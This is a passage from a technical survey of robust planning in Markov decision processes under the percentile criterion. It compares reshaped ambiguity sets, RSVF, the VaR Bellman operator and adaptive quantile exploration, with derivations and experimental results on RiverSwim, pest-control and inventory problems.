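| $L_1$ ball with weights in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Range for $p_3$ only, centered on its mean | None | 0.13 |
| Half-space, or exact quantile | 0.17 | 0.153 |

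The −0.06 and 0.16 come from Behzadian and colleagues, and the other two published figures come from Lobo and colleagues, who estimated the radius of the unweighted ball from 100 posterior samples. A set that contains the model with 80% probability can't yield more than the exact quantile, so 0.16 and 0.17 are too high. Sampling could cause errors of this size, since the probability of a return of at least 0.16 is about 78%. But the published weights and radius of the reshaped set give a level of only 0.08, so sampling error may not fully explain the discrepancy.

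The calculated levels still support reshaping. The radius of the unweighted ball, about 0.30, mostly reflects uncertainty about how the good outcomes divide between the first two states, and that division has no effect on the return. But the adversary can use the whole radius to raise $p_3$ from 0.05 to 0.20. Weighting the third state more heavily prevents much of this increase, and ignoring the first two states prevents even more.

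The result depends on the reference value $\lambda$. The weights in the example use $\lambda = 0$. The midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards, −0.375, is equally far from all three, so it gives equal weights and no improvement. The median, 0.25, puts all the weight on the third state and produces the 0.13 in the table. Behzadian and colleagues use the midpoint or the median, depending on the norm. After preliminary experiments, they decided that optimizing $\lambda$ was not worthwhile, though it would have been in this example.

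### How tight the levels are in experiments

Russel and Petrik compared Hoeffding sets, credible sets and RSVF by how far the guaranteed level was from the true optimal return. They also counted how often the chosen policy's true return fell below the guaranteed level. With an exact method at 95% confidence, it would fall below that level about 5% of the time.

The simplest test was a single transition to one of five states worth 1 to 5, with a flat Dirichlet prior and 200 simulated data sets for each sample size. RSVF gave the tightest levels of the three methods, followed by credible sets and then Hoeffding sets. The Hoeffding and credible levels never failed, while the RSVF level failed at the intended 5% rate. Credible sets had a larger advantage over Hoeffding sets in an inventory problem with an informative prior on demand.

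The other tests used complete MDPs. RiverSwim is a standard benchmark with six states in a row, in which an agent can drift downstream or swim against the current. With a flat prior, credible sets were only slightly better than Hoeffding sets there, but RSVF was much better. In a pest-control problem with 20 population levels, two actions and an informative prior, credible sets were clearly better than Hoeffding sets, and RSVF improved on them again. None of the robust methods' levels ever failed in either problem. RSVF thus lost its 5% failure rate as soon as there were several steps, as one would expect from a method that guards against the worst case at every pair. (The Hoeffding sets had help, because Russel and Petrik treated transitions missing from the data as impossible. This makes the levels tighter but gives up protection against rare events that have not yet happened.)

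Behzadian and colleagues tested reshaping on five problems, with 20 observations of every state-action pair. The table shows the levels for $L_1$ sets at $\delta = 0.05$, with the best return under the mean model for comparison.

| Problem | Mean model | Bayesian, unweighted | Bayesian, reshaped | Frequentist, unweighted | Frequentist, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 63,080 | 25,252 | 47,284 | 12,555 | 29,472 |
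| Machine replacement | −16.8 | −42.0 | −23.7 | −115.0 | −34.5 |
| Population control | −4,127 | −25,741 | −12,200 | −27,501 | −27,047 |
| Inventory | 163.1 | 3.6 | 15.0 | −8.9 | 0.9 |
| Cart-pole | 11.1 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

Reshaping raised the level in every case. According to Behzadian and colleagues, it reduced the loss relative to the mean model by an average factor of 2.8 for Bayesian sets and 1.6 for frequentist ones. The improvement was large in RiverSwim and machine replacement, but in the inventory problem even the reshaped Bayesian set guaranteed less than a tenth of the mean-model return. Weighted $L_\infty$ sets did better on the inventory problem, with a level of 19.8, but worse in RiverSwim, population control and cart-pole.

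They also tried choosing the $L_1$ weights with a cone program that minimizes a tighter bound on the span. This gave lower levels than the simple formula in all five problems, probably because weights with a smaller span at the old radius may need a larger radius afterwards.

The Bayesian sets gave higher levels than the corresponding frequentist ones throughout, but the comparison is biased in their favor. Behzadian and colleagues drew only 20 posterior samples for each Bayesian set, far too few to estimate the extreme quantiles that the union bound requires. At best, the radius is the largest of 20 distances, and a new sample would fall outside it about 5% of the time. With 20 independent uncertain pairs, the probability that all the sets contain the true model would be about 38% instead of 95%. The levels may still hold, since they can hold even when the sets don't contain the true model,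 but the theorem doesn't guarantee them. The frequentist sets have a smaller flaw. Their theory requires weights that don't depend on the data used for the radius, but the experiments used the same data for both.

The choice of $\delta$ also had surprisingly little effect. In population control, the unweighted Bayesian level was −25,706 for a planner who asked for the median return ($\delta = 0.5$) and −25,741 for one who asked for 95% certainty ($\delta = 0.05$). Even a failure probability of 0.5, divided among about 100 state-action pairs, leaves only 0.005 for each, and 20 samples are too few to distinguish that from 0.0005.

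As with the integer programs, the planner can replace the computed level with the policy's $\delta$-quantile on fresh posterior samples. In the two-step task, this would raise the level from 0.01 to 0.050 without changing the policy. Neither set of experiments reports this quantile, so they don't show how much of the improvement from RSVF or reshaping comes from better policies and how much from less pessimistic estimates of similar policies.

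## Taking a quantile at every step

Credible sets guard even against errors that barely affect the return. Lobo and colleagues avoid this by not using explicit sets. Their Bellman operator computes an action's one-step value under every model in the posterior and takes a low quantile of the results.

### The VaR Bellman operator

For a value function $v$, let $w_{s,a} = r_{s,a} + \gamma v$ be the vector whose entry for each successor state is the reward for that transition plus the successor's discounted value. If the next-state distribution is $p$, the action is worth $p^\top w_{s,a}$. With $\tilde p_{s,a}$ the uncertain distribution, the VaR Bellman operator is

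$$(\mathcal{T}v)(s) = \max_{a}\; \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big[\tilde p_{s,a}^\top w_{s,a}\big].$$

The step level $\alpha$ is not the planner's failure probability $\delta$, and in large problems it has to be much smaller.

Few posteriors give a formula for this quantile, so the algorithm works with sampled models:

1. Draw $M$ complete models from the posterior and keep the same ones throughout. Start with a value of zero in every state.
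2. For each state and action, compute the one-step value under each of the $M$ models.
3. Take the $\alpha$-quantile of these $M$ numbers.
4. Give each state the highest quantile among its actions, and record the action that attains it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no value changes by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the planner will accept.

Suppose the workshop's owner draws ten values of the wear probability $p$, of which the two highest are 0.40 and 0.33, and sets $\alpha = 0.1$. The quantile is then the second-lowest of the ten one-step values, because nine of the ten must be at least as high as the quantile. A good machine is worth more than a worn one, so a higher $p$ gives a lower value, and the second-lowest value comes from $p = 0.33$. In the first round, a good machine is worth 10 and a worn one is worth 2. In the second round, a good machine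 is worth $10 + 0.9\,(0.67 \cdot 10 + 0.33 \cdot 2) \approx 16.6$. A worn machine is worth $2 + 0.9 \cdot 2 = 3.8$ if the owner keeps it and −11 if the owner replaces it. The values converge to about 40.2 and 20, and the resulting policy is never to replace the machine.

Convergence follows from two properties of the operator. It is monotone, because raising the value of some states cannot lower any action's one-step value under any model, and therefore cannot lower the quantile. Also, adding a constant $c$ to every state's value adds exactly $\gamma c$ to every one-step value, since the probabilities sum to one, and so adds $\gamma c$ to the quantile. Now suppose that two value functions $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $c$ in every state, so that $u - c \le v \le u + c$. Applying the operator to all three gives

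$$\mathcal{T}u - \gamma c \;\le\; \mathcal{T}v \;\le\; \mathcal{T}u + \gamma c.$$

Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two value functions by at most $\gamma$. This makes the operator a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and the algorithm converges to it from any starting point. The same argument applies to the sampled version as long as the planner uses the same sampled models in every round.

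One round of the calculation takes about $S^2AM$ multiplications for $S$ states and $A$ actions, and Quickselect finds each quantile in time proportional to $M$. With 16 states, five actions, 1,000 models and a discount factor of 0.99, a size at which the integer programs ran out of time, a round takes 1.3 million multiplications. For rewards of at most 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about 900 rounds are enough, and a computer can finish them in seconds. However, the integer programs optimize the quantile of the whole return, which differs from this operator's fixed point.

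### The level needed at each step

For the fixed point to be a valid level, Lobo and colleagues set $\alpha = \delta/S$. To see why, take a deterministic policy $\pi$ and let $\hat v$ be the fixed point when the planner uses that policy's action in every state:

$$\hat v(s) = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big[\tilde p_{s,\pi(s)}^\top \hat w_{s,\pi(s)}\big], \qquad \hat w_{s,a} = r_{s,a} + \gamma \hat v.$$

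By the definition of VaR, the one-step value in state $s$ under the true model is below $\hat v(s)$ with probability at most $\alpha$. By the union bound, the probability that this happens in at least one of the $S$ states is at most $S\alpha = \delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, one true Bellman update of $\hat v$ gives at least $\hat v$ in every state, and by Russel and Petrik's argument for RSVF, $\hat v$ is then a lower bound on the policy's true values in all states simultaneously. The percentile criterion requires a lower bound only on the average value over starting states, so the average of $\hat v$ over those states is a valid level.

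Only states with uncertain transitions count towards $S$, because a known transition has no error to guard against. In the workshop, the transition from "good" is the only uncertain one, so the owner can use $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$. With the full posterior, the fixed point is 39.5, which equals the best level. Counting both states would give $\alpha = 0.05$ and a level of 37.9.

The argument works only for a deterministic policy. A randomized policy averages the one-step values of several actions, and the quantile of an average can be lower than the average of the quantiles. The two plants with independent failures each had a 5% level of 50, but the 5% level of their average was 0. This restriction doesn't affect the algorithm, because taking the maximum over actions always produces a deterministic policy.

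Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, use the same update for an agent that goes on collecting data and adapts its quantile as it learns. For a fixed posterior they prove a similar bound, with the step level

$$\bar\alpha = 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/S}.$$

This formula follows if the errors in different states are independent, as they are when each state-action pair has its own Dirichlet posterior. Each of the $S$ one-step conditions holds with probability at least $1-\bar\alpha$, so all of them hold with probability at least $(1-\bar\alpha)^S = 1-\delta$.

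For 20 states and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 0.00256 instead of 0.0025, which makes almost no difference. At $\delta = 0.5$, it gives 0.034 instead of 0.025. The union bound is slightly more conservative, but it holds for any correlation between errors, so it also works with hierarchical posteriors.

### The objective it actually solves

The operator has a fixed point even though, by the theorem of Benyamine and colleagues, the percentile criterion has no Bellman equation. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns the quantile of the whole return, and the fixed point is a nested quantile. Song and colleagues write it out for a policy that starts in state $s_0$:

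$$\hat v(s_0) = r_0 + \gamma\, \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P^1}\big[\, r_1 + \gamma\, \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{P^2}[\, r_2 + \cdots\,]\big)\big]\Big).$$

Here $P^1, P^2, \dots$ are independent draws from the posterior, one per step, whereas the percentile criterion uses a single draw for the entire run. The nested value is useful because it is easy to optimize and, with the corrected step level, never exceeds the $\delta$-quantile of the return.

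The bound can be loose even when each state has only one successor distribution and no protection is wasted on irrelevant errors. In the two-step task with return $XY$, the bound is 0.01, the same as for the robust MDP and about a fifth of the exact level.

The gap widens as the number of uncertain states grows. The exact 5% level for the sum of 20 independent normal contributions is 7.4 below the mean, but the nested calculation with $\alpha = 0.0025$ subtracts 56. Without the correction, at $\alpha = 0.05$, it would still subtract 33. Matching the exact margin would require $\alpha \approx 0.36$ at each step, a value specific to this example.

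A planner can therefore tune $\alpha$ by solving the problem for several values and comparing the $\delta$-quantiles of the resulting policies' returns on fresh models from the posterior. If $\alpha$ is above the corrected level, the fixed point is no longer guaranteed to be a valid level, so the planner should estimate the chosen policy's quantile on another fresh sample and promise that estimate instead.

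### The ambiguity set behind the quantile

The VaR operator is also a robust Bellman operator, with a set that changes with the value function:

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}^{v} = \big\{\, p \;:\; p^\top w_{s,a} \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[\tilde p_{s,a}^\top w_{s,a}] \,\big\}.$$

The set contains every next-state distribution whose one-step value is at least the quantile. The lowest one-step value in the set is the quantile, so an adversary restricted to this set produces the same update as taking the quantile. At the fixed point, the sets stop changing, and the policy is optimal for an ordinary rectangular robust MDP with those sets.

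Unlike RSVF, which may never stop, the VaR operator recomputes the quantile for the current value function in each round and always converges.

To compare the implicit sets with credible regions, Lobo and colleagues study the limit of plentiful data. The posterior for one state-action pair is then approximately normal, with its mean at the true distribution $p^*$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma/N$ that shrinks with the number of observations $N$. The one-step value is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so it is approximately normal too, and its quantile is

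$$p^{*\top} w - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\,\sqrt{\frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w}{N}}.$$

This is also the lowest one-step value over an ellipsoid centred on $p^*$, with its shape given by $\Sigma$. The same ellipsoid works for every $w$, so in the limit the implicit set no longer depends on the value function. Its radius, measured in standard deviations along each direction, and the radius that a credible ellipsoid of the same shape needs are

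$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{\sqrt N}.$$

In the second formula, $\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}$ is the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom. A credible region has to contain the whole vector of probabilities, whose squared distance from the centre is a sum of $S-1$ squared normal errors. This sum grows with the number of states. The VaR operator only has to bound one weighted combination of those errors, which is a single normal variable regardless of the number of states.

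| States | Step level $\alpha$ | Radius of VaR set $\times \sqrt N$ | Radius of credible region $\times \sqrt N$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 3.08 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 8.14 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.33 | 3.64 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 3.09 | 9.24 | 3.0 |

The first two rows hold $\alpha$ fixed, as the theorems do, and the last two use the step level that guarantees $\delta = 0.05$. The VaR radius then grows with the number of states, but only from 2.33 to 3.09, because a normal quantile increases very slowly as $\alpha$ shrinks.

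With five states and $\alpha = 0.05$, the smaller ellipsoid has only a 39% chance of containing the true distribution. With 50 states, it almost never contains it. The one-step guarantee still holds with 95% probability because, as with RSVF, it concerns only one value function.

Lobo and colleagues prove that a credible region of any shape must, in some direction, extend beyond the VaR ellipsoid by at least the ratio in the table, but that direction need not matter for the policy. A reshaped set like those of Behzadian and colleagues can be narrow in directions where the value changes quickly and wide elsewhere, and may then add little conservatism. The ratio is also smaller if each state has few possible successors. A RiverSwim agent can reach at most three states in one step. If the planner knows this, the chi-squared distribution has two degrees of freedom instead of four, and the ratio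 at $\alpha = 0.01$ is 1.3.

### How much return the bound gives up

Let $y^*$ be the best level under the percentile criterion and $\hat\rho$ the level that the VaR operator guarantees with $\alpha = \delta/S$. For $\delta$ below one half, Lobo and colleagues prove that

$$y^* - \hat\rho \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\Big(\mathrm{VaR}_{1-\frac{1-\delta}{S}}\big[\tilde p_{s,a}^\top \hat w_{s,a}\big] - \mathrm{VaR}_{\frac{\delta}{S}}\big[\tilde p_{s,a}^\top \hat w_{s,a}\big]\Big).$$

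The bracket is the distance between a high and a low quantile of the one-step value. Under the best policy, the probability that the one-step value exceeds its high quantile in at least one state is at most $1-\delta$. So with probability at least $\delta$, the one-step value exceeds the planner's assumption by no more than the bracket in every state, and the policy's return is at most $\hat\rho$ plus the bound. The $\delta$-quantile of that return is therefore also at most $\hat\rho$ plus the bound. For 20 states, $\delta = 0.05$ and normally distributed one-step values, the bracket is about 4.5 standard deviations. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is about 45 standard deviations.

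If only one state has uncertain transitions, both quantiles in the bracket are the $\delta$-quantile and the bound is zero. The operator therefore gave the exact level in the workshop, and the stepwise calculation was correct for the process that keeps returning to the same state.

The proof assigns one action to each state, so the comparison is with the best deterministic policy. For the robot in the room with two doors, the operator evaluates each door separately and therefore gives a level of 0, as a rectangular set does. No deterministic stationary policy guarantees more than 0, but a randomized one does. Lobo and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it ignores correlations across states and actions, and they suggest an operator based on CVaR as one possible remedy.

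As data accumulate, the loss disappears at the rate

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} \sqrt{N}\,(y^* - \hat\rho) \;\le\; \frac{2\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta/S)\,\sigma_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{8\ln(S/\delta)}\;\sigma_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt N$ is the largest standard deviation of any one-step value. Halving this bound takes four times the data, while doubling the number of states raises it only slightly if $\sigma_{\max}$ stays the same.

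Song and colleagues describe how the pessimism arises for a fixed policy whose own trajectory supplies the data. In a state with $n$ visits, the quantile lowers the estimate of the expected next value by an average of about

$$\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}[V(s')]}{n}},$$

where $V(s')$ is the true value of the next state. If that value has a standard deviation of 10 and the planner has seen 100 visits, a step level of 0.0025 lowers the estimate by 2.8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reduction of this size in every state lowers the value of the policy by about 25. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the average reduction vanishes, and above 0.5 it becomes a bonus for rarely visited states.

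### Errors from sampling

The algorithm estimates extreme quantiles from a finite number of models. For a single state-action pair, Lobo and colleagues show that to estimate the quantile within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\zeta$, for small $\varepsilon$, it is enough to draw

$$M \approx \frac{\ln(2/\zeta)}{2\,\eta^2\varepsilon^2}$$

models, where $\eta$ is the probability density of the one-step value at the quantile. In the far tail this density is small and the required number is enormous. For a normally distributed one-step value, an error of a tenth of a standard deviation and $\zeta = 0.05$, the formula gives 17,000 models at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 3.1 million at $\alpha = 0.0025$. It is pessimistic, because the inequality behind it allows for errors as large in the tail as in the middle of the distribution. The usual standard error of a quantile gives about 1,700 and 16,000 models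 instead.

Errors in single steps can accumulate, but the fixed point computed from samples differs from the exact one by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest one-step error. The algorithm also picks the action with the highest estimated quantile, which reintroduces the optimizer's curse.

A planner can avoid estimating quantiles by assuming a normal posterior. The one-step quantile is then the mean minus $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ standard deviations, so the planner needs only the mean and covariance of the transition probabilities. This is risky at small step levels when there is little data. In the earlier example with three final states and a Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior, the normal formula puts the return's quantile at 0.03 for $\alpha = 0.0025$, but the exact value is −0.07. The return falls below 0.03 with probability 2.1%, more than eight times the intended 0.25%.

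### Results in three domains

Lobo and colleagues tested the operator on RiverSwim (5 states, 2 actions), a pest-control problem (50 states, 5 actions), and an inventory problem (30 states, 30 actions). They used two versions of the pest-control problem, with different numbers of posterior samples. For each problem they built a posterior from logged transitions with Dirichlet priors and drew two separate sets of models from it. They trained each method several times, each time on a random 80% of the first set, and computed the $\delta$-quantile of each resulting policy's return on the second set.

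This design measures how good the policies are, whereas the earlier experiments with RSVF and reshaped sets measured the level each method guarantees. The table shows the results at $\delta = 0.05$, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest control, small | Pest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR operator | 68.5 ± 5.1 | 458.0 ± 0.7 | −3,102 ± 430 | −4,577 ± 147 |
| VaR operator, normal | 67.3 ± 0.0 | 452.8 ± 0.0 | −4,006 ± 9 | −4,570 ± 39 |
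| Credible $L_1$ set | 67.3 ± 0.0 | 369.7 ± 0.0 | −5,615 ± 80 | −6,013 ± 1,178 |
| Credible $L_1$ set, reshaped | 67.9 ± 3.8 | 454.1 ± 4.2 | −5,290 ± 1,084 | −5,408 ± 225 |
| Credible $L_\infty$ set | 67.3 ± 0.0 | 199.4 ± 39.0 | −7,909 ± 42 | −9,034 ± 84 |
| Credible $L_\infty$ set, reshaped | 67.3 ± 0.0 | 199.4 ± 39.0 | −7,712 ± 56 | −8,378 ± 126 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 ± 1.5 | 460.6 ± 0.0 | −3,647 ± 95 | −6,933 ± 154 |
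| Hoeffding set | 51.5 ± 6.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −8,648 ± 60 | −9,127 ± 141 |
| Hoeffding set, optimized | 50.8 ± 4.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −8,640 ± 2 | −9,164 ± 14 |

The clearest gains are in pest control. In the larger version, the operator's 5% level is about 15% better than the best credible set's, and the normal approximation does as well as the operator. In the small version, the normal approximation is about 900 worse than the operator but still beats every credible set.

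In RiverSwim, the operator and the credible sets are nearly tied. Four methods have the same score with no variation, so they probably found the same policy. In the inventory problem, the soft-robust method, which Lobo and colleagues describe as maximizing the mean return, did slightly better than the operator. The reshaped $L_1$ set came close to the operator, so most of the gain over the plain credible set in this problem does not require the operator.

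At $\delta = 0.15$ the operator still did best in both pest-control problems and roughly matched the soft-robust method on inventory. At $\delta = 0.3$ the soft-robust method did better in RiverSwim and the larger pest-control problem. Lobo and colleagues suggest that maximizing the mean works well when the planner needs less protection, but note that the soft-robust method has no guarantee against the worst cases. The step correction, if the planner uses it, may also put the operator at a disadvantage. With 50 states, even $\delta = 0.3$ requires a step level of 0.006, so the operator plans for very unlikely errors although the planner asked for only 70% certainty.

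## Choosing the confidence level when more data can be gathered

Caution has a further drawback when an agent keeps collecting data, because the agent's policy determines what it observes. A low quantile lowers the estimated value of actions the agent has little data on, so the agent avoids them and never collects the data that might have raised those estimates.

Suppose the earlier choice between an alternative known to be worth 4.5 and an uncertain action with 11 recorded transitions now comes up every week. At $\delta = 0.05$ the uncertain action has a level of 4.32, so the agent takes the alternative. This adds no transitions to the record, so the next week the level is still 4.32 and the agent makes the same choice. The uncertain action is really worth 5.3, so the agent loses 0.8 a week for as long as it keeps the same $\delta$.

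Further data corrects the estimate of an overrated action once the agent tries it, but an underrated action can stay underrated because the agent avoids it. The 5th percentile of the posterior distribution of an action's value is below the true value with 95% posterior probability, so a cautious agent that plans with this percentile underrates nearly every uncertain action. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual remedy, which is to take some possibly suboptimal actions to gain information for later decisions.

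Song and colleagues call the problem a self-confirming trap and construct a version in which the agent must give up reward to explore. A safe action gives a fixed reward each period and keeps the agent in the same state. Probing gives no reward for one period but reveals which of two models is true. Under the good model, the agent can then move to a state that gives a reward of 1 in every later period. Under the bad model, the same move leads to a state that gives no reward, so the agent should take the safe action instead.

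Suppose the safe reward is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9 and the good model has a probability of 80%. Staying safe is worth 5. Probing and then acting on the result is worth 8.1 under the good model and 4.5 under the bad one, or 7.4 on average. At $\delta = 0.1$ the level of this plan is 4.5, which is less than 5, so the agent rejects it under the percentile criterion even though it makes full use of what the agent learns. Probing is also worth 4.5 under the stepwise quantile from the previous section. The safe action reveals nothing about the models, so the agent keeps choosing it forever.

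The usual measure of such losses is regret, the sum over all steps of the difference in value between the best policy and the agent's current one. If the good model is true, the difference is 3.1 at every step, so regret grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### Paying for observations

Sometimes a planner can gather more data before committing to a policy. For planners who can spend money, time or computation on reducing uncertainty about the parameters, Delage and Mannor proposed a cost-effective exploration strategy in their 2007 paper. Under the percentile criterion, one way to value an observation is by how much it is expected to raise the best performance level the planner can guarantee at the chosen confidence level.

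In the weekly choice, the alternative has the best level before any new data, at 4.5. The posterior gives the probability of each possible result of one more trial.

| Next transition | Probability | New 5% level of the uncertain action | Best level available |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the successor worth 10 | 36% | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| To the successor worth 5 | 50% | 4.37 | 4.5 |
| To the successor worth −1 | 14% | 3.80 | 4.5 |

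The trial raises the best level by about 0.05 on average. If the planner will use the resulting policy a thousand times, the trial is worth about 46. It is worth nothing to a planner who maximizes the posterior mean, because that planner would choose the uncertain action whatever the result. The action's mean is 5.93 now and would still be 5.47 after the worst result. Data can therefore be valuable under the percentile criterion even when it would not change a risk-neutral planner's choice.

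Valuing observations one at a time can make the planner stop gathering data too early. If the alternative were worth 4.7, no single result could lift the uncertain action above it, so the planner would value one trial at zero and stop. But 11 more transitions in the same proportions would raise the uncertain action's level to about 4.9. The planner therefore has to consider gathering observations in batches.

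Gathering data before acting is a different problem from learning while acting. In *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) study bandits, which are decision problems with several actions and no changing state, and judge a learner only by the action it recommends at the end. They consider this measure appropriate when trying an action uses up resources rather than sacrificing rewards. It suits laboratory tests of a machine part, but a doctor who learns by treating patients also has to count the results of those treatments.

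### How the quantile's bias fades

Song and colleagues deal with learning while acting, using the stepwise quantile with a level $\alpha$ that changes over time. They first determine how far the quantile value of a fixed policy $\pi$ is from its true value. Let $N$ be the number of observed transitions, $\bar n_s$ the long-run share of them that start in state $s$, and $z_\alpha$ the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. As $N$ grows,

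$$\sqrt N\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)\,(\hat v_\alpha - v) \;\to\; \mathcal N\big(\gamma z_\alpha \sigma,\; \gamma^2\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(s)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[v(s')]}{\bar n_s}.$$

Here $v$ is the true value function, $\hat v_\alpha$ is the quantile value function, and $s'$ is the next state. In a single step, the quantile is approximately the estimate from the observed frequencies plus $z_\alpha$ standard errors. That estimate has a random error of about one standard error. Multiplying by $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ carries the errors from each state to the states that lead to it.

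The systematic part of the gap has the sign of $z_\alpha$, so it is a penalty below $\alpha = 0.5$ and a bonus above it. The random part doesn't depend on $\alpha$. Both parts shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so a hundred times as much data makes the gap ten times smaller. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the one-step estimate is on average 1.28 standard errors too low for any $N$, but the standard error becomes negligible as $N$ grows.

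The theorem assumes that the data come from the policy under evaluation and that every state keeps receiving a positive share of the visits, so it does not show that a cautious agent only has to wait. In the trap, the agent never probes, so its estimate of what probing leads to stays the same however many safe periods it records.

### A level that rises for neglected actions

The adaptive method therefore gives each state-action pair its own quantile level, which depends on how often the agent has tried the pair. In round $k$ the level is

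$$\alpha_k(s,a) = \max\Big\{\,1 - c\; r_k(s,a)\,\frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt k}\,,\;\; \alpha_{\min}\Big\}.$$

The ratio $r_k(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the pair divided by the average over all pairs, with an untried pair counted as having one visit. The planner chooses the floor $\alpha_{\min}$ and the constant $c$. (Song and colleagues write $\delta$ for $c$, which is unrelated to the failure probability.) The table shows the levels for $c = 5$ and $\alpha_{\min} = 0.2$, the settings of one of their experiments.

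| Round $k$ | Average number of visits | A quarter of the average | A twentieth of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| 450 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

At first the visits are fairly even and nearly every pair is at the floor, so the agent is cautious everywhere. As the visits become uneven, the levels of rarely visited pairs rise past 0.5, and uncertainty about them starts to count in their favor. With these settings and 12 pairs, a pair the agent has never tried passes 0.5 after about 12 rounds.

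The rounds are pseudo-episodes of random length. After each step, the agent continues the current round with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise starts a new one, so a round lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, or 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$. At the start of each round, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the Dirichlet posterior with all the transitions so far.
2. It computes the quantile level for every pair.
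3. It solves the stepwise quantile problem by value iteration.
4. It follows the resulting policy until the round ends.

A round reaches its $(i+1)$-th step with probability $\gamma^i$, which is also the weight that discounting gives to the reward at that step. The expected undiscounted total over a round therefore equals the expected discounted return. Rounds of random length also save computation, because the agent solves about $(1-\gamma)T$ planning problems in $T$ steps instead of one at every step.

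### Two regret bounds

Song and colleagues bound the Bayesian regret, which is the expected regret when nature draws the true model from the prior. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T \ge S^2A$ steps, it is at most of order

$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{SAT\,\ln\frac{e}{1-\alpha_{\min}}}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{c\,SA\sqrt T}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Regret that grows like $\sqrt T$ means that the average loss per step goes to zero, whereas in the trap it stays at 3.1.

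The proof relies on optimism. In round $k$, the quantile for a pair is below the true expected next value with posterior probability at most $1-\alpha_k(s,a)$. The ratios $r_k$ average to one, so these probabilities add up to at most $c\,SA\ln(2k)/\sqrt k$. Summing over rounds gives the second term of the bound. When no quantile is too low, the agent's value function is at least as high as the true optimal one, so its loss is at most the amount by which it overrates its own policy. For a pair with $n$ visits, the error in one step is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and adding these errors over $T$ steps gives the first term.

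The second bound compares the agent with a planner who always uses the floor level. It measures how much the agent's policies lose, by that planner's own pessimistic evaluation, and is of order

$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{SAT\,\ln\frac{1}{\min\{\alpha_{\min},\,1-\alpha_{\min}\}}}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

Exploration therefore loses little reward in the long run, even by a cautious standard. But both bounds apply to expected totals, and neither limits the probability that the policy in a particular round performs below a given level.

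The bounds are also too loose to be of much use for runs of realistic length. With 12 pairs, $c = 5$ and 4,500 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$, the explicit version of the second term in the first bound is about 7 million, while regret cannot exceed 45,000 when rewards are at most 1. Song and colleagues note that $c = 1/\sqrt{SA}$ reduces this term to the same order as the first term and matches the best known Bayesian rate. For 12 pairs, this gives $c \approx 0.29$, and the level for a pair with an average number of visits never falls below 0.70. A planner who chooses $c$ for the better rate therefore loses most of the early caution the schedule is meant to provide.

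### Experiments with and without costly mistakes

Song and colleagues compared the adaptive method with fixed levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and with posterior sampling, which draws one model from the posterior in each round and acts as if it were true. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

The first test used 6-state and 10-state versions of RiverSwim, where the large reward is at the far end of the river. The adaptive method had lower regret than posterior sampling in both and reached the far end sooner. With 6 states, the agent with a fixed level of 0.1 stayed near the start and earned close to the small local reward of 0.005 per step, while the 0.5 agent reached the far end more often. With 10 states, all three fixed levels left the agent near the start, and regret grew roughly linearly. Removing the pessimism was therefore not enough in the longer river, where the agent needed some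 optimism to keep swimming.

In the second test, an agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid to a goal worth 1, and a shortcut drops it into a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9. Each attempt to leave a hole succeeds with probability 0.2, so getting out takes five steps on average. All the quantile methods had lower regret than posterior sampling, which sometimes draws a model in which the shortcut looks safe. A fixed level of 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but the more cautious level of 0.1 sometimes did worse than 0.3.

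Song and colleagues also estimated the 0.1-quantile of each current policy's return under that agent's own posterior, and the adaptive method generally had the highest. Because the posteriors differ, a higher quantile may reflect better data rather than more caution.

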